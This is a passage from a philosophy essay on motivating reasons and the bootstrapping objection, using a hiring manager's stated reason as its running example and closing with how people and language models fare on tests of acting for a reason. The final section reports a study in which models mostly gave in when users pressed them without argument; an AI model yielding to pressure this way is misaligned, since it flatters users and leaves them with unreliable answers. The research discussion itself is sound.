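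Whether a manager like the first Frank has a motivating reason depends on the theory of reasons. She reads the samples, but her liking for one finalist makes his prose seem better, so swapping the samples would not change her choice. On Sandis's view, she still acts on the consideration that he writes better, because she believes it. Someone who thinks a motivating reason should make a person responsive to the facts would say she does not yet have one. This stricter standard is more useful to a firm that wants good writers. The firm could apply it by removing the names from the samples, and a manager who then hired good writers would satisfy both views.

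### Whether adopting a reason can make it a good one

These tests show what moves the manager, but not whether it should. The post involves writing, so good writing already counts in a finalist's favour, and her case can't show whether adopting a reason makes it count for more. A worthless reason makes a better example. Suppose her stated reason had been A's beautiful handwriting, though people do the job entirely on computers. Over the following year she becomes attached to the idea, and her choices come to pass all four tests for handwriting. Does good handwriting now count in favour of the next applicant?

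The usual answer is no, and philosophers call the argument for it the bootstrapping objection. They normally state it about intentions. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, imagines that you have no reason for or against some act and happen to decide to do it. If the decision were a reason, you would now have one reason in favour and none against, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could have this effect. He credits the objection to Michael Bratman, whose version concerns a person who goes against her own judgement. Suppose the manager thinks that client skills matter most for a post but, through weakness, decides to hire for writing anyway. If her decision were a reason, it would support whatever steps would get her a good writer, and it might give her more reason to take them than not, although she thinks the decision a bad one.

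Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, quotes at length Broome's main example, which is about a trip to Paris. The reasons against going are slightly stronger, but you miscalculate and decide to go. Soon afterwards, having invested nothing in the plan, you notice the mistake. If the reasons weighed 51 against and 49 for, and deciding to go added 3 to the case for going, that case would now win by 52 to 51, and your mistaken decision would have made itself correct. Broome says you should obviously change your mind.

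The same could happen with the post that was half writing and half client work. If praising A's writing gave the manager a reason to hire writers, that reason could make the weaker candidate the right choice.

Smith thinks that philosophers have accepted the bootstrapping objection too easily. All the standard examples involve intentions that went wrong through wickedness, weakness or bad arithmetic, and he thinks they are a poor basis for a general conclusion. He replies to the Paris case that even if your decision gave you a reason to go, discovering the mistake would give you a stronger reason to think again, so you should still change your mind. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, goes further and argues that every version of Broome's objection fails.

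Smith does not claim to have shown that intentions are reasons, and his defence would not help the manager much even if he had. He defends intentions that come from reasonably good deliberation, and she adopted her reason by guessing at her own motives. He describes someone who drunkenly decides to go to France in the hope of befriending the singer Serge Gainsbourg. By luck, France is the best place for him to go, because flights are cheap and his friends will be there. Smith says he should still drop the plan and think again when sober, after which he will decide to go for better reasons. The manager is in a similar position with "A writes better". If she finds out how she came by the reason, she should reconsider what the post requires. She will probably conclude that writing does matter, and will then have a better basis for her view than her remark to her colleague, but if the reason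 was handwriting, she will drop it.

### Reasons that people create

In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2009) argues that some reasons come to us from outside, while we make other considerations into reasons through an act of will. She starts from the fact that one rational person may have most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach or go scuba diving. She doubts that facts about their psychology and surroundings can explain this difference.

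Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, compares promises with commitment in love. A promise gives a person a reason to keep it because there is already a rule about promises. Chang thinks that commitment to a partner triggers no existing rule, and that the commitment itself gives the person special reasons to look after that partner. In a later paper, *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang admits that the power to create reasons by willing or saying so seems mysterious, and she looks for an explanation.

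According to Brunero's summary in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Chang and Thomas Scanlon think that intentions can make this kind of difference only between options that a person already has sufficient, but not conclusive, reason to choose. Chang could therefore agree with Broome about the handwriting, if the better qualified applicant has the stronger case. Brunero thinks that a version of the bootstrapping objection defeats this restricted view as well. One difficulty is that if a commitment weighs enough to break a tie, it seems that it should also outweigh a very small advantage on the other side, and so sometimes justify choosing the slightly worse option. Someone who holds the restricted view has to explain why the commitment loses all its weight as soon as the options are no longer level.

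Smith shares the intuition about ties. When the reasons are evenly balanced, he thinks it is entirely reasonable to let a person's own decision settle it, and better than tossing a coin. Suppose two finalists are equally suitable, one for his writing and the other for his skill with clients. If the manager has made good writing her team's standard, Chang and Smith can say that she has more reason to hire the writer. Broome can reply that she may hire either without any extra reason.

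Even on Chang's view, saying "A writes better" probably wouldn't be enough to create a reason. Chang's examples are commitments that people make, whereas the manager was answering a question about the past and did not think she was deciding anything. She would have to do something more, such as resolve to put writing first from now on. The remark may have led her to that resolution, but the reason would come from the resolution.

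### What other people do with the reason

A position between Broome's and Chang's depends on the people who hear the reason. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, describes an offer of thirty dollars now for mowing a lawn over the next ten weeks while its owner is away. Mowing the lawn was not worth the effort before, but once you have sincerely agreed to it, nobody would call you irrational for doing it. Mintoff uses the case to ask how an intention could make this difference. But you have also taken the money, and the owner has gone away expecting you to mow. These external facts may explain the change without the intention.

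The same could be true of a stated reason. If the manager's colleague relied on her remark and urged his shy friend to apply for the next post, the friend might have given up a weekend to prepare samples. Broome specifies that you have invested nothing in going to Paris, but here other people have invested something. If it is wrong to lead people to count on something and then ignore them, the manager has a new reason. That reason comes from a general rule about how to treat others, as the reason to keep a promise does, so she has not created it out of nothing.

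Here too she owes her colleague only consistency or an explanation, and she can often meet that obligation by warning him early that the next post needs somebody who is good with clients. The strength of the reason is also limited by how sensible it was for him to rely on what she said. A formal statement of hiring policy would justify a weekend's work, but a remark in the corridor might not.

The content of the stated reason also limits the duty. If she had said "A will fit in better here" and her colleague had then looked for people like those already in the office, she would owe him an apology for misleading him, but not a hiring policy that is unfair to everyone else. So her colleague's reliance on a made-up reason can give her a real reason to explain herself, but she should still hire on merit.

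### How people and language models do on the tests

The evidence about people weakly supports the difference test and hardly bears on the others. In experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, arguing for a swapped answer seemed to change people's views more than confirming it did, but people answered the same questions each time, so the content test remains open. On refutation, Haidt's interviews suggest only that people's verdicts had not rested on the arguments they lost. On pressure, Tetlock and colleagues found that people defended positions they had already stated, but a stubborn person would do that too.

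For language models, the evidence is mixed on whether the content of a stated reason affects later choices. In Rastogi's study, supplying the facts that models said were missing changed their choices only slightly more often than adding irrelevant sentences did. In Shkolnikov's trading experiment, the aim influenced models even when their answers worked against it. In the cheese experiment, an explanation did carry over to new kinds of choice, but researchers had written it.

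The models in Wu's experiment mostly gave in when a user pressed them without offering an argument, which is some evidence against treating their explanations as motivating reasons. The refutation test remains open for models too.

If a chatbot passed all four tests within a conversation, but only while "A writes better" remained in its context, it should still count as acting for that reason. Similarly, a forgetful manager who keeps a note on her desk with the words "read the samples first" can act for the reason on the note each time she reads it. A chatbot normally has no such note when it starts a new conversation.

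Even if the chatbot passed, people could disagree about whether it had a motivating reason. On Davidson's account, such a reason requires an attitude and a belief. If an attitude is whatever plays the right part in producing choices, the chatbot would have one. Gubelmann, who thinks that only autonomous organisms have intentions, would presumably say that its choices merely fit such a reason. More trials would not settle this dispute, or the one between Broome and Chang, because in each case both sides could accept every result. But an experiment with the finalists' samples could test whether the manager's remark changes whom she hires next, and we could ask her colleague whether he relied on it.
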